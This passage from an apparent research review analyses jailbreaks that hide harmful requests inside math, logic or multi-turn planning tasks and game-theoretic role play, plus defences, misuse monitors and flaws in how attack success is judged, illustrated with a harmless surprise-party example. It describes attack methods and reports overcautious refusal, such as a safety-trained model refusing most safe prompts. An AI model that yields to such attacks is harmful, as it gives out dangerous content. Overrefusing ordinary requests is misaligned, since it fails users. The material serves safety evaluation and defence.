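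Model size alone could explain much of the pattern. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model follows a complicated question and then produces something relevant to the harmful request inside it. A weak model may fail at this without refusing. *JailMeter* (2026), which re-ran eleven jailbreaks on twelve Llama and GPT models, found that smaller models sometimes had lower success rates because they failed to follow multistep prompts and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers.

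The table fits that account fairly well. Most of the increase is in the step up from the smallest model. The attack's success rate rises 21 points as AIME scores go from 29% to 50%, but only 10 more as they go from 50% to 80%. The similarly sized 7B and 8B models differ by three points. It would help to know how many of the smallest model's failures were refusals and how many were muddled attempts at the problem.

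*RealSafe-R1* provides more evidence on the same family of models, but for other attacks. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues scored five distilled models on StrongREJECT's prompts, first in their original wording and then with two jailbreaks, PAIR and PAP. In PAIR, a helper model keeps revising the prompt in response to the target's replies. PAP uses persuasion to get the target to comply, and the version tested relies on misrepresentation.

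| Distilled model | AIME 2024 | Plain requests | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.0% | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 7B | 62.2% | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 8B | 50.6% | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 14B | 66.7% | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 32B | 73.6% | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The larger models did better on plain requests and worse against PAIR, and persuasion affected all five about equally. (The AIME scores differ a little from those in the first table, as expected from a test with thirty questions.) PAIR's prompts can be elaborate, and perhaps the smallest model couldn't understand them well enough to be misled. A general loss of caution doesn't explain the larger models' greater vulnerability to PAIR, because they did better on plain requests.

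Even this isn't quite consistent. On a set of 254 harmful prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT, the larger distilled models fully refused less often, from 78.2% for the 1.5B model down to 49.6% for the 32B. So whether stronger reasoners are less safe depends on the attack and, for plain requests, on who wrote them.

The relationship can reverse across generations of models. *JailMeter* found that jailbreaks generally succeeded less often on newer Llama and GPT models, which suggests that improvements in safety training can outpace whatever risk comes with greater ability. We can't use a correlation within one developer's family of models, released at about the same time, to predict whether that will happen.

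A fairer test would hold the base model fixed and change only the reasoning training. Comparing R1 with DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, would only partly do this, because both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base but their later training differed in more than reasoning. A later section covers such controlled comparisons.

### Ordinary models do about as badly

HauntAttack's own results contain a stronger objection to blaming reasoning training. Ma and colleagues also tried embedding on instruction models, which developers fine-tune to follow requests but don't put through reasoning training. On two tasks, the attack's average success rates were:

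| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction models | 66% | 81% |
| Reasoning models | 69% | 76% |

The reasoning models were three points more vulnerable on one task and five points less vulnerable on the other. If reasoning training were the main source of the weakness, the instruction models should have been clearly safer on both. These averages show no sign of a large effect from reasoning training, but a modest one could be hidden in them because the two groups contain different models with different amounts of safety training.

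This shouldn't be too surprising, since MathPrompt and LogiBreak had already worked on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, neither of which is a reasoning model. Ordinary models can also solve word problems, and they see a good deal of worked reasoning during pre-training. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that DeepSeek-V3-Base was pre-trained on a substantial amount of mathematics and code, and infers that this included many reasoning traces.

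The comparison therefore counts against the claim that the training which turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model creates the vulnerability to embedding. It leaves open the broader possibility that problem-solving ability makes a model vulnerable. In one sense it must, because a model that can't follow Dana's walking problem can't reveal the venue by solving it.

### Do harder questions make it worse?

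HauntAttack also claims that harder questions carry more risk. This is plausible, since a model working on a difficult problem might pay less attention to the content of any one condition. If Dana's route to the boathouse had three legs at different speeds and a stop along the way, the assistant would have to keep track of those details as well as the fact that it shouldn't discuss the boathouse.

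Embedding succeeded more often with MATH questions than with the easier GSM8K questions on eight of the eleven models. If difficulty made no difference and each model were equally likely to go either way, MATH would have the higher success rate on eight or more models about one time in nine. The evidence is even weaker than that suggests, because several of the models are distilled from R1 and so are hardly independent tests.

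The two collections differ in content as well as difficulty. GSM8K consists of short word problems about everyday matters, such as prices and journeys, while MATH covers subjects like algebra, geometry and probability at high-school and competition level. A harmful request might stand out more in an everyday story than in an abstract problem, or it might fit in better. Either effect could change the success rate regardless of difficulty.

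Researchers could check this with MATH, whose problems are graded from level 1 to level 5. They could embed the same requests in easy and hard problems on one subject and see whether the rate rises with the level. They would need to match the subjects carefully, because the mix of topics varies from level to level, as *DeepSeek-R1* notes. The human grading may also be a poor guide to how hard the problems are for a model.

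### Models with extra safety training

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tried to fix this weakness by giving the distilled R1 models additional refusal training, which produced the RealSafe models. They had noticed that R1 often mentions the risks of a request in its chain of thought and then complies anyway, and concluded that it already had some awareness of safety but needed to learn to act on it. They gave R1 a set of harmful prompts, with an instruction to look out for risks and refuse clearly if it found any. They discarded the responses in which it failed to refuse, which left 10,000 responses to direct requests and 5,000 to jailbreak prompts. They then trained the distilled models on the remaining responses for a single pass.

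All five RealSafe models scored 0.00 on StrongREJECT's plain prompts. PAP's scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.10, while PAIR remained somewhat more effective, scoring between 0.02 and 0.27.

Ma and colleagues tried embedding on two of the RealSafe models. The older jailbreaks they used for comparison now had success rates close to zero. Embedding's success rate stayed higher, falling from 84% to 46% on one model and from 89% to 13% on the other.

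The training data may explain the contrast with the older jailbreaks. The 5,000 jailbreak prompts came from a collection that *JailBreakV* (2024) built using several existing attacks, including PAP and a method that tries to overload the model with a demanding task. The RealSafe models had therefore probably been trained to refuse persuasion much like that in the tests. They had probably never been trained to refuse embedding, which was newer than the collection. WildJailbreak has the same limitation.

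It is harder to say why one model improved so much more than the other. One possibility is that some RealSafe models became much too ready to refuse. All 15,000 of their training examples end in a refusal, so α would be 1 in the weighted loss given earlier, and no examples would teach the model when to answer. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts, many of them worded to sound dangerous. Full refusals of these safe prompts rose from 8.4% to 88.8% for the 7B model, from 6.8% to 35.6% for the 8B, and from 4.8% to 18.8% for the 32B. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the increase slight, which understates the 7B result.

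A model that refuses nearly nine in ten safe prompts will resist many attacks, whether or not it can recognize them. But the 7B model still solved 94.9% of the problems in a 500-question sample of MATH, slightly more than before the safety training. It seems to have treated ordinary mathematics as harmless while refusing almost anything that contained an alarming word. Embedding a harmful request in a problem would hide it poorly from such a model, because the request's wording may still be readable.

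Researchers could test whether the safety-trained models also refuse harmless questions by embedding harmless conditions in the same reasoning questions, some in alarming words, and counting the refusals. The equivalent test for the family's assistant would be to ask how many plates forty guests at Dana's surprise party will need if each uses two. An assistant that refuses to multiply forty by two because the question mentions the party would keep the venue secret from Dana, but it would also fail to help the caterer with a harmless question.

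## Turning the request into a planning conversation or a game

Dana has so far put everything into one message, but she could also spread her request over a conversation. Suppose she says that she is planning a dinner and asks which places in town seat forty people. The assistant lists five, including the boathouse. She then asks which of the five she could still book for Saturday evening, and it lists the other four. Dana already knows that her party is on Saturday evening and that forty people are coming, so she can work out that it is at the boathouse. Neither of her messages mentions the party, and the second reply, which reveals the venue, doesn't mention the boathouse.

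The exercise about sets had both conditions in one message, so anyone who solved it would identify the venue and could notice what it was. In the conversation, each question is a reasonable step in planning a dinner. The assistant would have to combine its two answers to see what they reveal, and a filter that reads one message at a time can't do that.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this conversational risk accumulation. In their definition, g is the risk score that a filter gives a turn when it sees only that turn, and G is the score it would give with the earlier turns in view. A conversation qualifies if

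- the conversation as a whole breaks the policy,
- g stays below a threshold τ on every turn, and
- G reaches a threshold θ on at least one turn.

Whether a conversation meets the definition also depends on the filter. If someone builds a better single-turn filter, some conversations will no longer qualify.

Splitting a harmful goal into steps can draw much more harmful output from a model, even without any mathematics or logic. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) took 132 harmful goals and compared asking for each one outright with having a simulated user work towards it over several turns. The multi-turn approach raised the harm score from 9.85% to 86.36% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.76% to 42.42% on Qwen3-4B, and from 0% to 14.39% on GPT-5 mini. They selected goals that divide naturally into at least three stages, so the gap may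 be smaller for simpler requests. A longer conversation also gives the model more chances to write something harmful.

These results make it harder to judge an attack that combines several turns with reasoning tasks, because the turns alone might account for much of its success.

### RACE

Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced an attack of this kind, RACE, in *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*. RACE turns a harmful request into a reasoning task and works through it with the target model over a few turns. Each turn looks like part of an ordinary problem, and the model produces the harmful content while solving it.

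On 50 requests from AdvBench, RACE succeeded 91.3% of the time on average across six conventional models, compared with 2.3% for the plain requests. On HarmBench's 400 textual requests, the figures were 66.7% and 12.8%. The researchers also tried the 50 AdvBench requests on reasoning models, and RACE succeeded on 82% of them with OpenAI's o1 and 92% with DeepSeek's R1. The six conventional models ranged from 84% to 100% on the same requests, so these two reasoning models were no easier to attack. (Each request is worth two percentage points here, and a later section works out how uncertain that makes the figures.)

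The researchers compared RACE with four existing attacks, the strongest of which was TAP, in which a helper model repeatedly rewrites the request. RACE beat TAP by 19 points on AdvBench and 12 on HarmBench. On HarmBench, RACE was only 0.3 points ahead on Gemma and 0.5 on Qwen, so almost all of its lead came from the other four models. Averaged over the six models, RACE's lead over each of the four attacks was smaller on HarmBench than on AdvBench. Ying and colleagues write that its advantage was more pronounced on HarmBench, but the 62.3-point gap they cite is its largest lead over any one attack on any one model.

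None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reasoning tasks. When the researchers removed parts of RACE's search procedure one at a time, the success rate fell by up to 14 points. They didn't test a version that kept the search but replaced the reasoning tasks with ordinary conversation. If that version did nearly as well, the reasoning would matter much less than the attack's name implies.

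The number of attempts allowed also affects success rates. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) re-ran five other multi-turn attacks under matched conditions. On GPT-4o, a tighter limit on attempts cut one attack's success rate from 64.8% to 30.8%, while another's rose slightly, from 74.2% to 79.3%. Requiring three judges to agree cut a third attack's rate from 86.8% to 17.6%. RACE was not among the five, so its figures could fall a lot under the same conditions or hardly at all.

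### Commonsense tasks did better than symbolic ones

Ying and colleagues compared four kinds of reasoning task that RACE can use on three open models, again with the 50 AdvBench requests. Attacks using commonsense tasks succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% for mathematical tasks, 86.0% for causal tasks and 85.3% for symbolic tasks.

The symbolic tasks were the least successful at getting requests past a model's safeguards, and the tasks closest to everyday talk were the most successful. The difference is modest, at 12 conversations out of 150, but even a tie would have been evidence against the idea that formal notation is what makes these attacks work. The result also fits the earlier suspicion that LogiBreak worked mainly by breaking up the original sentence, since a commonsense task can do that without any symbols.

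The order may also reflect the small size of the three models, which had seven to nine billion parameters and may have had trouble following the symbolic tasks. Formal tasks might therefore work better as jailbreaks on stronger models, although jailbreaks can evidently succeed without them.

### Defences that look at one message

Ying and colleagues tested RACE against four defences. ICD adds examples of refusals to the prompt, and Self-Reminder tells the model to check that its answer is safe. SmoothLLM and JailGuard both make small changes to the prompt and compare the replies. These are RACE's average success rates over the six conventional models, worked out from the individual results:

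| Defence | AdvBench (50 requests) | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| ICD | 86.3% | 64.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 81.7% | 58.1% |
| JailGuard | 78.0% | 55.3% |
| Self-Reminder | 71.0% | 50.5% |

Self-Reminder helped most, reducing RACE's success rate by an average of about 18 points (the researchers calculated 17.6), but RACE still succeeded on more than two thirds of the AdvBench requests. SmoothLLM and JailGuard probably did little because RACE writes in natural language, which keeps its meaning when a few characters change. Such defences work better against attacks that depend on an exact string.

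All four defences were designed for single messages, so none of them examines how a conversation has developed. The results therefore show that RACE gets past some older defences, but not how it would perform against one that analyses the whole conversation.

### Giving the model something to win

Dana could also give the assistant a reason to reveal the secret. She might have it play a contestant in a made-up quiz who earns a point for each true detail about a party. She can still ask her question in plain words, but the assistant now loses the quiz if it keeps the secret.

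*To Survive, I Must Defect* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds jailbreaks on this idea. Its main scenario adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two suspects each decide whether to talk, and gives higher payoffs for more detailed disclosures. On the same kind of 50-request AdvBench subset, as scored by one of the paper's judges, the attack succeeded every time on GPT-4o and R1 and 70% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

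They also added the parts of the attack one by one on GPT-4o mini, which gives a rough idea of what the game contributes:

| Version of the request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 4% |
| Role play | 60% |
| Role play and game | 84% |
| Role play, game and an attacker model that adapts to replies | 100% |

Role play alone added 56 points over the plain request, and the game added another 24 points, or 12 requests. Most of the improvement therefore came without payoffs, although Sun and colleagues call the game its main source. The game version also gives the model a more elaborate story and more pressure to be specific, either of which might help even without payoffs.

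Changing the game made little difference to the success rate. Scenarios based on an auction and a contest to guess other people's judgements succeeded on 90% to 100% of the requests, depending on the game and which judge scored the responses. The researchers take this as evidence that the approach works across game mechanisms. But the results would be the same if the model were responding to the fiction and the demand for detail, which all the scenarios share.

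### The payoff condition

To explain the effect, Sun and colleagues treat the model as a player choosing between responses. Each response y has a safety value, and the scenario adds a payoff with a weight λ:

score(y) = safety(y) + λ × payoff(y)

They borrow a rule from game theory called quantal response, which describes players who usually choose the better option but sometimes don't:

probability of y = exp(β × score(y)) ÷ (sum of exp(β × score) over all possible responses)

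The number β is an inverse temperature. The player nearly always picks the highest-scoring response when β is large, and picks almost at random when β is close to zero.

Now compare a safer response with a riskier one. The riskier response loses some safety value and gains some scenario payoff, and it becomes the more probable of the two when

λ × payoff gain > safety loss

Suppose the assistant has only two options, to keep the venue secret or to name the boathouse. Naming it costs 3 in safety and gains 4 points in the quiz, and β is 1. The probability that it names the boathouse is then

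1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(4λ − 3)))

| Scenario weight λ | 4λ − 3 | Probability of naming the boathouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |

At a weight of 0, the assistant ignores the quiz and gives the secret away in about one in twenty conversations. At 0.75, the gain from the quiz exactly cancels the safety loss. At 1, the assistant gives the secret away in nearly three out of four conversations, although the safety loss is the same. This is a version of override, since the assistant still counts the harm but the gain from the quiz outweighs it.

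However, the formula can fit any behaviour. Suppose the family finds that the assistant names the boathouse 73% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.73 ÷ 0.27 is about 1, so λ × gain − loss has to equal 1. A weight of 1, a gain of 4 and a loss of 3 would give that result, but so would a weight of 0.5, a gain of 8 and a loss of 3. So would a weight of 1, a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, which would mean that the quiz had made the secret seem less worth keeping. These are different accounts of what went on in the model, and the 73% figure isn't enough to tell which is right. Unless someone measures the weight in some other way, the formula only redescribes the behaviour.

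Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their probability rule is an "interpretive reparameterization" and rely on the safety and scenario terms to give it content. They state their condition as a conjecture and list the lack of a proof among the study's limitations. But if we accept the formula, the condition follows in a line of algebra and needs no further proof. The open question is whether a model has a safety loss and a scenario weight that remain stable from one situation to another.

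The terms are flexible enough to explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results in two ways. On the full AdvBench set, 129 requests failed on Claude according to two judges, and 128 of those failures were outright refusals. The other six models had 32 failures between them, of which three were refusals and the rest were vague answers. The data fit equally well with Claude losing more by being unsafe or with it giving less weight to the game.

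An experiment could test the formula. When β is 1, the 5% rate for the plain request implies a safety loss of about 3, and the 73% rate for the quiz implies that λ × gain is about 4. If the family doubles the points for each detail, and the assistant values them in proportion, λ × gain becomes 8 and the rate should rise to about 99%. If they keep the story but award the points for discretion, the rate should fall to about 0.1%. If the assistant names the boathouse just as often when doing so loses points, the payoffs can't explain its behavior. The study doesn't include this test because all its games rewarded disclosure.

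### Recognising where a conversation is going

The list of four places Dana could still book was harmless on its own, but comparing it with the earlier list of five revealed the venue. Reading replies in context should therefore help, and Anthropic has some evidence that it does. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a system that checks prompts and replies separately with a single classifier that reads each reply together with what came before it. Human testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the separate checks and 2 in 226,000 queries to the single classifier, about half the rate. The second rate is based on only two vulnerabilities, and the systems were guarding different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that the difference in models mattered much.

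Recognising a harmful direction over many turns is harder to test, because harmful and harmless conversations in a dataset may differ in ways unrelated to harm. Mishra and colleagues point out that in one older test set, every harmful conversation has three user turns and every harmless one has one, so a program could separate them perfectly by counting turns. They built a set in which the harmless conversations match the harmful ones in length and topic. On a version with more varied wording, a simple combination of warning signals, such as how far the conversation had drifted from its opening subject, scored about 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model they trained for this task scored 0.92 on a separate set of conversations written by people.

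In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a model to assess the conversation before each reply, then counted how many attacks still succeeded and how many harmless requests the model still answered.

To assess the conversation, the model first checks for eleven signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or splitting a task into parts, and lists any it finds. It then makes the best case that the user means no harm and the best case that the user does, and scores each. From these it gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers, answers with caution or declines. In Dana's case, the innocent reading is that she wants to book a dinner, and the harmful one is that she is narrowing down the venue of her party.

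The training data included 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones on sensitive topics. Miah and colleagues cut off each attack conversation at every user turn, so the model had to judge it at each stage without knowing how it would end. During reinforcement learning, they penalised the model more for rating the risk one level too low than one level too high.

The training cut the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 74.9% to 14.5%, measured on 120 harmful behaviours excluded from the training data. The best competing defence, STAIR, left it at 31.4%. On Qwen3-8B, the same training cut the average from 77.0% to 13.8%.

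Two of the seven attack methods were absent from the training data, but the defence still cut their success rates from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%. The defended model also fully answered 93.3% of harmless prompts that sound sensitive, about the same as the original model's 93.0%, while STAIR answered only 53.1%. A version of Self-Reminder adapted to conversations cut the attacks' average success rate to 44.0%, but only 61.1% of the harmless prompts were answered. Ying and colleagues hadn't measured the effect on harmless prompts when they tested Self-Reminder against RACE.

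The model also noted signs of manipulation more often as the attacks went on. It noted at least one on 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, but almost never did so in ordinary conversations. The rise may be partly due to selection, because attacks that succeed early can end before the seventh turn, so the later turns may come disproportionately from attacks the model was already resisting.

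The sensitive but harmless prompts were all single messages, so we don't know how often TRACE would refuse a nurse who asks a long series of questions about overdoses. She might look more like an attacker than someone who asks only one. The harmless multi-turn conversations in the training data mostly avoided sensitive subjects, and those in the test may have too. RACE wasn't one of the seven attacks, so TRACE's effect on reasoning tasks in particular is also untested.

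A monitor must also give its warning at the right time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) studied transcripts in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests to an AI agent. They marked the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the point where it carries out the goal, and checked whether a monitor's first warning fell inside it. When they allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful ones. But the monitors that judged the agent's actions gave their first warning within that stretch only 33% to 50% of the time.

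Nearly all the mistimed warnings came too early, often at harmless preparatory steps. The equivalent for the family's assistant would be refusing to say which places in town seat forty people. One model wrote all the transcripts, including the results of the agent's tools, so the timing might differ with real users. Pramod and colleagues also made copies of the transcripts in which the agent refuses at its first opportunity to do harm. With most of the models they tried, the monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, which suggests that the monitors were partly reacting to what the user wanted, whether or not the agent went along.

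## What counts as success when the answer is a solved problem

Judges that score jailbreaks can count a harmless response as a success, much as monitors sometimes flag transcripts in which the agent refused. Formal problems create more chances for this mistake, because a model can solve the whole problem without providing any harmful information.

Suppose Dana has a helper model write her exercise about the two sets. It could end in any of four ways:

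| What happens | The assistant's answer | What Dana learns |
|---|---|---|
| It solves only the abstract problem | Exactly one place is in both sets | Nothing |
| It adds a vague illustration | The place might be a restaurant or a hall | Nothing |
| It answers a drifted version, because the helper wrote "Friday" for "Saturday" | The Rose Hotel | The wrong venue |
| It supplies the secret | The boathouse | The venue |

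None of the four answers is a refusal, so a judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts them all as successes. A judge that checks whether each answer names a venue counts two. A judge needs Dana's original question and the family's plans to count only one. The attack success rate is therefore 100%, 50% or 25%, depending on the judge. In real tests, judges usually have the original request but nothing like the family's plans.

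Nguyen and colleagues found a large distortion of this kind when they disguised 50 AdvBench requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then sent them to three models. The success rate was 96.0% according to a judge that looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model following StrongREJECT's rubric. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

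Which judge is stricter depends on the attack. With a third judge, a fine-tuned classifier, the translation attack scored 62.7%, but an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction scored zero. The fiction attack scored 37.3% on the StrongREJECT rubric. Someone has to label the responses by hand to find out which judge is wrong.

### How far judge error could move an average

Bethany and colleagues did compare their judge with people. On 100 randomly chosen responses from the MathPrompt experiment, human labels agreed with the HarmBench classifier 87% of the time. The researchers don't say whether the classifier was too lenient or too strict on the other 13, which matters because

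true rate = measured rate − false alarms + missed successes

with each term a share of all responses. If the 13% disagreement held throughout and consisted entirely of false alarms, the average success rate of 73.6% would fall to about 61%. If it consisted entirely of missed successes, the average would rise to about 87%. An even split would leave it unchanged. The check was also small. With 100 responses, the real disagreement could plausibly be as high as 21%, which would widen the range to between 53% and 95%.

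An agreement rate of 87% may also overstate how well the judge distinguishes harmful responses from harmless ones. If people would have labelled 87% of the responses harmful, a judge that called every response harmful would also have agreed with them 87% of the time.

MathPrompt's main finding still holds, since even 53% is far above the rate of about 1% for plain questions. Comparisons between models are less certain. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.5% and Claude 3 Opus 65.8%, but if the 13% were all false alarms on Haiku and all missed successes on Opus, the true rates would be 74.5% and 78.8%, making Opus the more vulnerable model.

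Judge error may well differ between plain and reformulated requests too. When a plain request fails, the response is usually a refusal, which is easy to label. When a reformulated one fails, the response may be a solved problem with a vague illustration. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes, and wrongly flags 1% of the failures for plain requests but 20% for reformulated ones. If the true success rate were 40% for both, the judge would report

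plain: 0.9 × 40% + 0.01 × 60% = 36.6%

reformulated: 0.9 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 48.0%

The judge's errors alone would have created an 11-point gap. These error rates are hypothetical. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5-Nano as the judge in their comparison of encodings without a human check, so nobody knows its real error rates there. They acknowledge that its yes-or-no labels don't show whether an output is actionable.

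Judge error is unlikely to explain the whole result, however. The reported success rate for reformulated requests was 56% on the four models tested on every version. If the true rate were only 8%, like that of plain requests, a judge that caught 90% of successes would have to mislabel more than half of the failures as successes to produce that figure.

### Judging only the relevant part of the answer

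*JailMeter* directly tests judges on difficult cases. The researchers collected 330 responses that GPT-4o mini gave to eleven kinds of jailbreak, leaving out obvious refusals. People labelled a response a success only if the model had understood the original request and answered it completely.

The researchers then tried eight existing judges, including the HarmBench classifier, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, and the judge from a benchmark called JailbreakRadar. The published percentages imply that 73 of the 330 responses were real successes, and that these judges did as follows:

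| Judge | Responses flagged | Real successes among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 305 | 72 | 29% |
| HarmBench classifier | 116 | 62 | 80% |
| Llama Guard | 0 | 0 | 78% |
| JailMeter | 74 | 69 | 97% |

Llama Guard classified 78% of the responses correctly even though it missed every successful jailbreak, because most of the responses were failures. The HarmBench classifier, which was also used to evaluate MathPrompt, would have given a success rate of 35%, while people found 22%.

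MathPrompt's rate doesn't seem to be inflated to the same degree. Only 53% of the responses that the classifier flagged in this test were real successes. If that were true of MathPrompt, the classifier and the human labellers would have disagreed on about 34% of responses because of false alarms alone, but Bethany and colleagues found 13% disagreement. The two sets of responses probably differed in kind, or the people labelling them applied different standards.

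JailMeter's own method first cuts the response into pieces and extracts those that bear on the original request. Two model-based checks then score the extract for relevance and conciseness, and the system combines the scores:

quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness)

Here β sets the penalty for padding. Suppose the assistant explains to Dana what an intersection is and then names the boathouse. With β at 0.5, an extract that includes the explanation might score 0.9 for relevance and 0.6 for conciseness, giving a quality of 0.7. Cutting the explanation might raise conciseness to 1 and quality to 0.9. The system revises the extract until quality stops improving or it reaches a limit, and a final model checks whether the extract answers the request. If the assistant had said only that one place is in both sets, no extract could include the venue.

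The last step alone, applied to the full response, was 88% accurate. Extracting the evidence once raised accuracy to 91%, and the repeated revisions raised it to 97%.

JailMeter leads partly because its developers also wrote the labelling rule, while the other judges' creators had different rules in mind. The demand for a complete answer is also debatable. "Somewhere on the river" is incomplete, but if the town has only one venue on the river, Dana knows where to go.

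The researchers used a smaller, faster version of JailMeter to re-score the eleven attacks, and several did much worse than in their original papers. These were typically attacks that restate a request, split it up or revise it repeatedly. The researchers attribute the drop to semantic drift, in which the rewritten prompt moves away from the original request and the model answers something else without refusing, as the assistant did when it named the Rose Hotel.

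None of the eleven attacks used mathematical or logical reformulation. The closest were two that recast requests as programming tasks. Reformulation looks at least as prone to drift, because the helper has to choose new sets, predicates and conditions, but JailMeter didn't measure this. LogiBreak's similarity check wouldn't reliably detect such drift, because replacing "Saturday" with "Friday" changes only one word of Dana's exercise.

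### How much fifty requests can show

Even a perfect judge would leave some uncertainty, because the test requests are a sample of those an attacker might make. RACE's success rates of 82% on o1 and 92% on R1, which Ying and colleagues measured on 50 requests, come to 41 and 46 successes. One way to calculate a 95% interval for a rate p measured on n requests is the Wilson formula:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

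This gives intervals of roughly 69% to 90% for o1 and 81% to 97% for R1. They overlap considerably, so the test doesn't establish that R1 is more vulnerable.

Both models faced the same requests, which in principle allows a sharper comparison, but a difference of five requests is still too small to show that one model is more vulnerable. The evidence would be strongest if R1 answered five requests that o1 resisted and the two models gave the same result on all the others. Even then, if the models were equally vulnerable, the same model would answer all five one time in sixteen by chance.

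HarmBench has 400 requests, so the confidence interval for a single model's attack success rate is roughly five percentage points either way. RACE's 0.3-point lead over TAP on Gemma amounts to about one request.

Zhang and colleagues write that they have no random variation to report because they ran each prompt once, with settings that make a model give the same answer every time. (The GPT-5 models don't accept those settings.) Fixed answers remove the variation between runs, but a different set of requests could still give a different result. In their own data on GPT-5, formal logic beat set theory by 32.1% to 27.7% on HarmBench but trailed it by 48.0% to 52.0% on JailbreakBench. They argue that formal logic works better on the newer GPT-5 models, but its average advantage comes almost entirely from GPT-5 Mini.

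### Why the rates don't form a league table

The main experiments differ in nearly every choice that affects the rate:

| Attack | Requests | Judge | What counts as success | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathPrompt | 120 from mixed sources | HarmBench classifier | A "harmful" label on one response | 73.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues' three reformulations | 159 from HarmBench, 100 from JailbreakBench | GPT-5-Nano | A "jailbreak" label on one response | 46.3%, 55.9% |
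| HauntAttack | 520 from AdvBench | DeepSeek-V3 | A risk score of at least 6 out of 10 | 71% |
| RACE | 50 from AdvBench, 400 from HarmBench | A language model | Any unsafe content, within three turns by default | 91.3%, 66.7% |

RACE has the highest rate in the table, but its rate drops by about 25 points when the same six models are tested on HarmBench requests. Its judge is also instructed to check whether the response contains unsafe content, including descriptions of violence and misleading information, not whether it fulfils the original request. An answer that drifted from that request could therefore count as a success if it was unsafe in some other way.

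The threshold for success also affects the reported rate. Ma and colleagues count a risk score of 6 the same as a 10, and they didn't assess how usable the answers were. How they combine results affects the rate even more. On OpenAI's o3-mini, their six question templates succeeded 50% of the time on average, and the best one succeeded 69% of the time. If a request counts as a success when any of the six templates works, the rate is 97%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a single rate is incomplete for this reason, and that researchers should also describe how the rate varies across the versions of an attack they tried.

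A comparison between models can be unfair even when a study uses the same judge and threshold for all of them. When a harmful request is embedded in a problem, much of the harmful content appears in the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's models often don't display. Ma and colleagues note that this limited their assessment of those models. A low success rate could mean that the model refused, or that the judge saw less of its output.

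*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together make success rates comparable. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. The paper likens a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Comparing HauntAttack's any-of-six rate with MathPrompt's single-attempt rate is much the same mistake. The second condition fails when a judge gives false alarms mainly on solved problems.

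Even for comparisons within a single study, someone should check the judge separately on each kind of prompt.

### Whether the answers are any good

A response can be on topic and complete but still wrong. Most judges can't tell, because they would need to be experts in the dangerous subject. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology, used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. Their measure is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

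jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

The accuracy when jailbroken covers only the questions that the model answers. For example, an assistant might hold the plans of 100 families, each with a secret venue. When free to discuss the plans, it names the right venue 96 times. When told to keep the venues secret but jailbroken with a set exercise, it names a venue 80 times and is right 60 times, so its accuracy is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. The jailbreak tax is (96 − 75) ÷ 96, or about 22%. A judge without the plans would report a success rate of 80%, although the assistant revealed only 60 of the 100 secrets.

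The loss of accuracy, or jailbreak tax, varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of GSM8K problems, but PAIR cut its accuracy by up to 91%, leaving about 8% of its answers correct. Filling the prompt with many examples of forbidden questions and answers barely reduced the model's accuracy. An attack's success rate didn't predict its tax, and the tax wasn't consistently higher on harder problems.

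The researchers also reworded GSM8K problems to sound dangerous, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training made it refuse most of them. PAIR and TAP then got answers more than 99% of the time, but the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26% compared with problems about unicorns and magic potions, which controlled for the odd subject matter.

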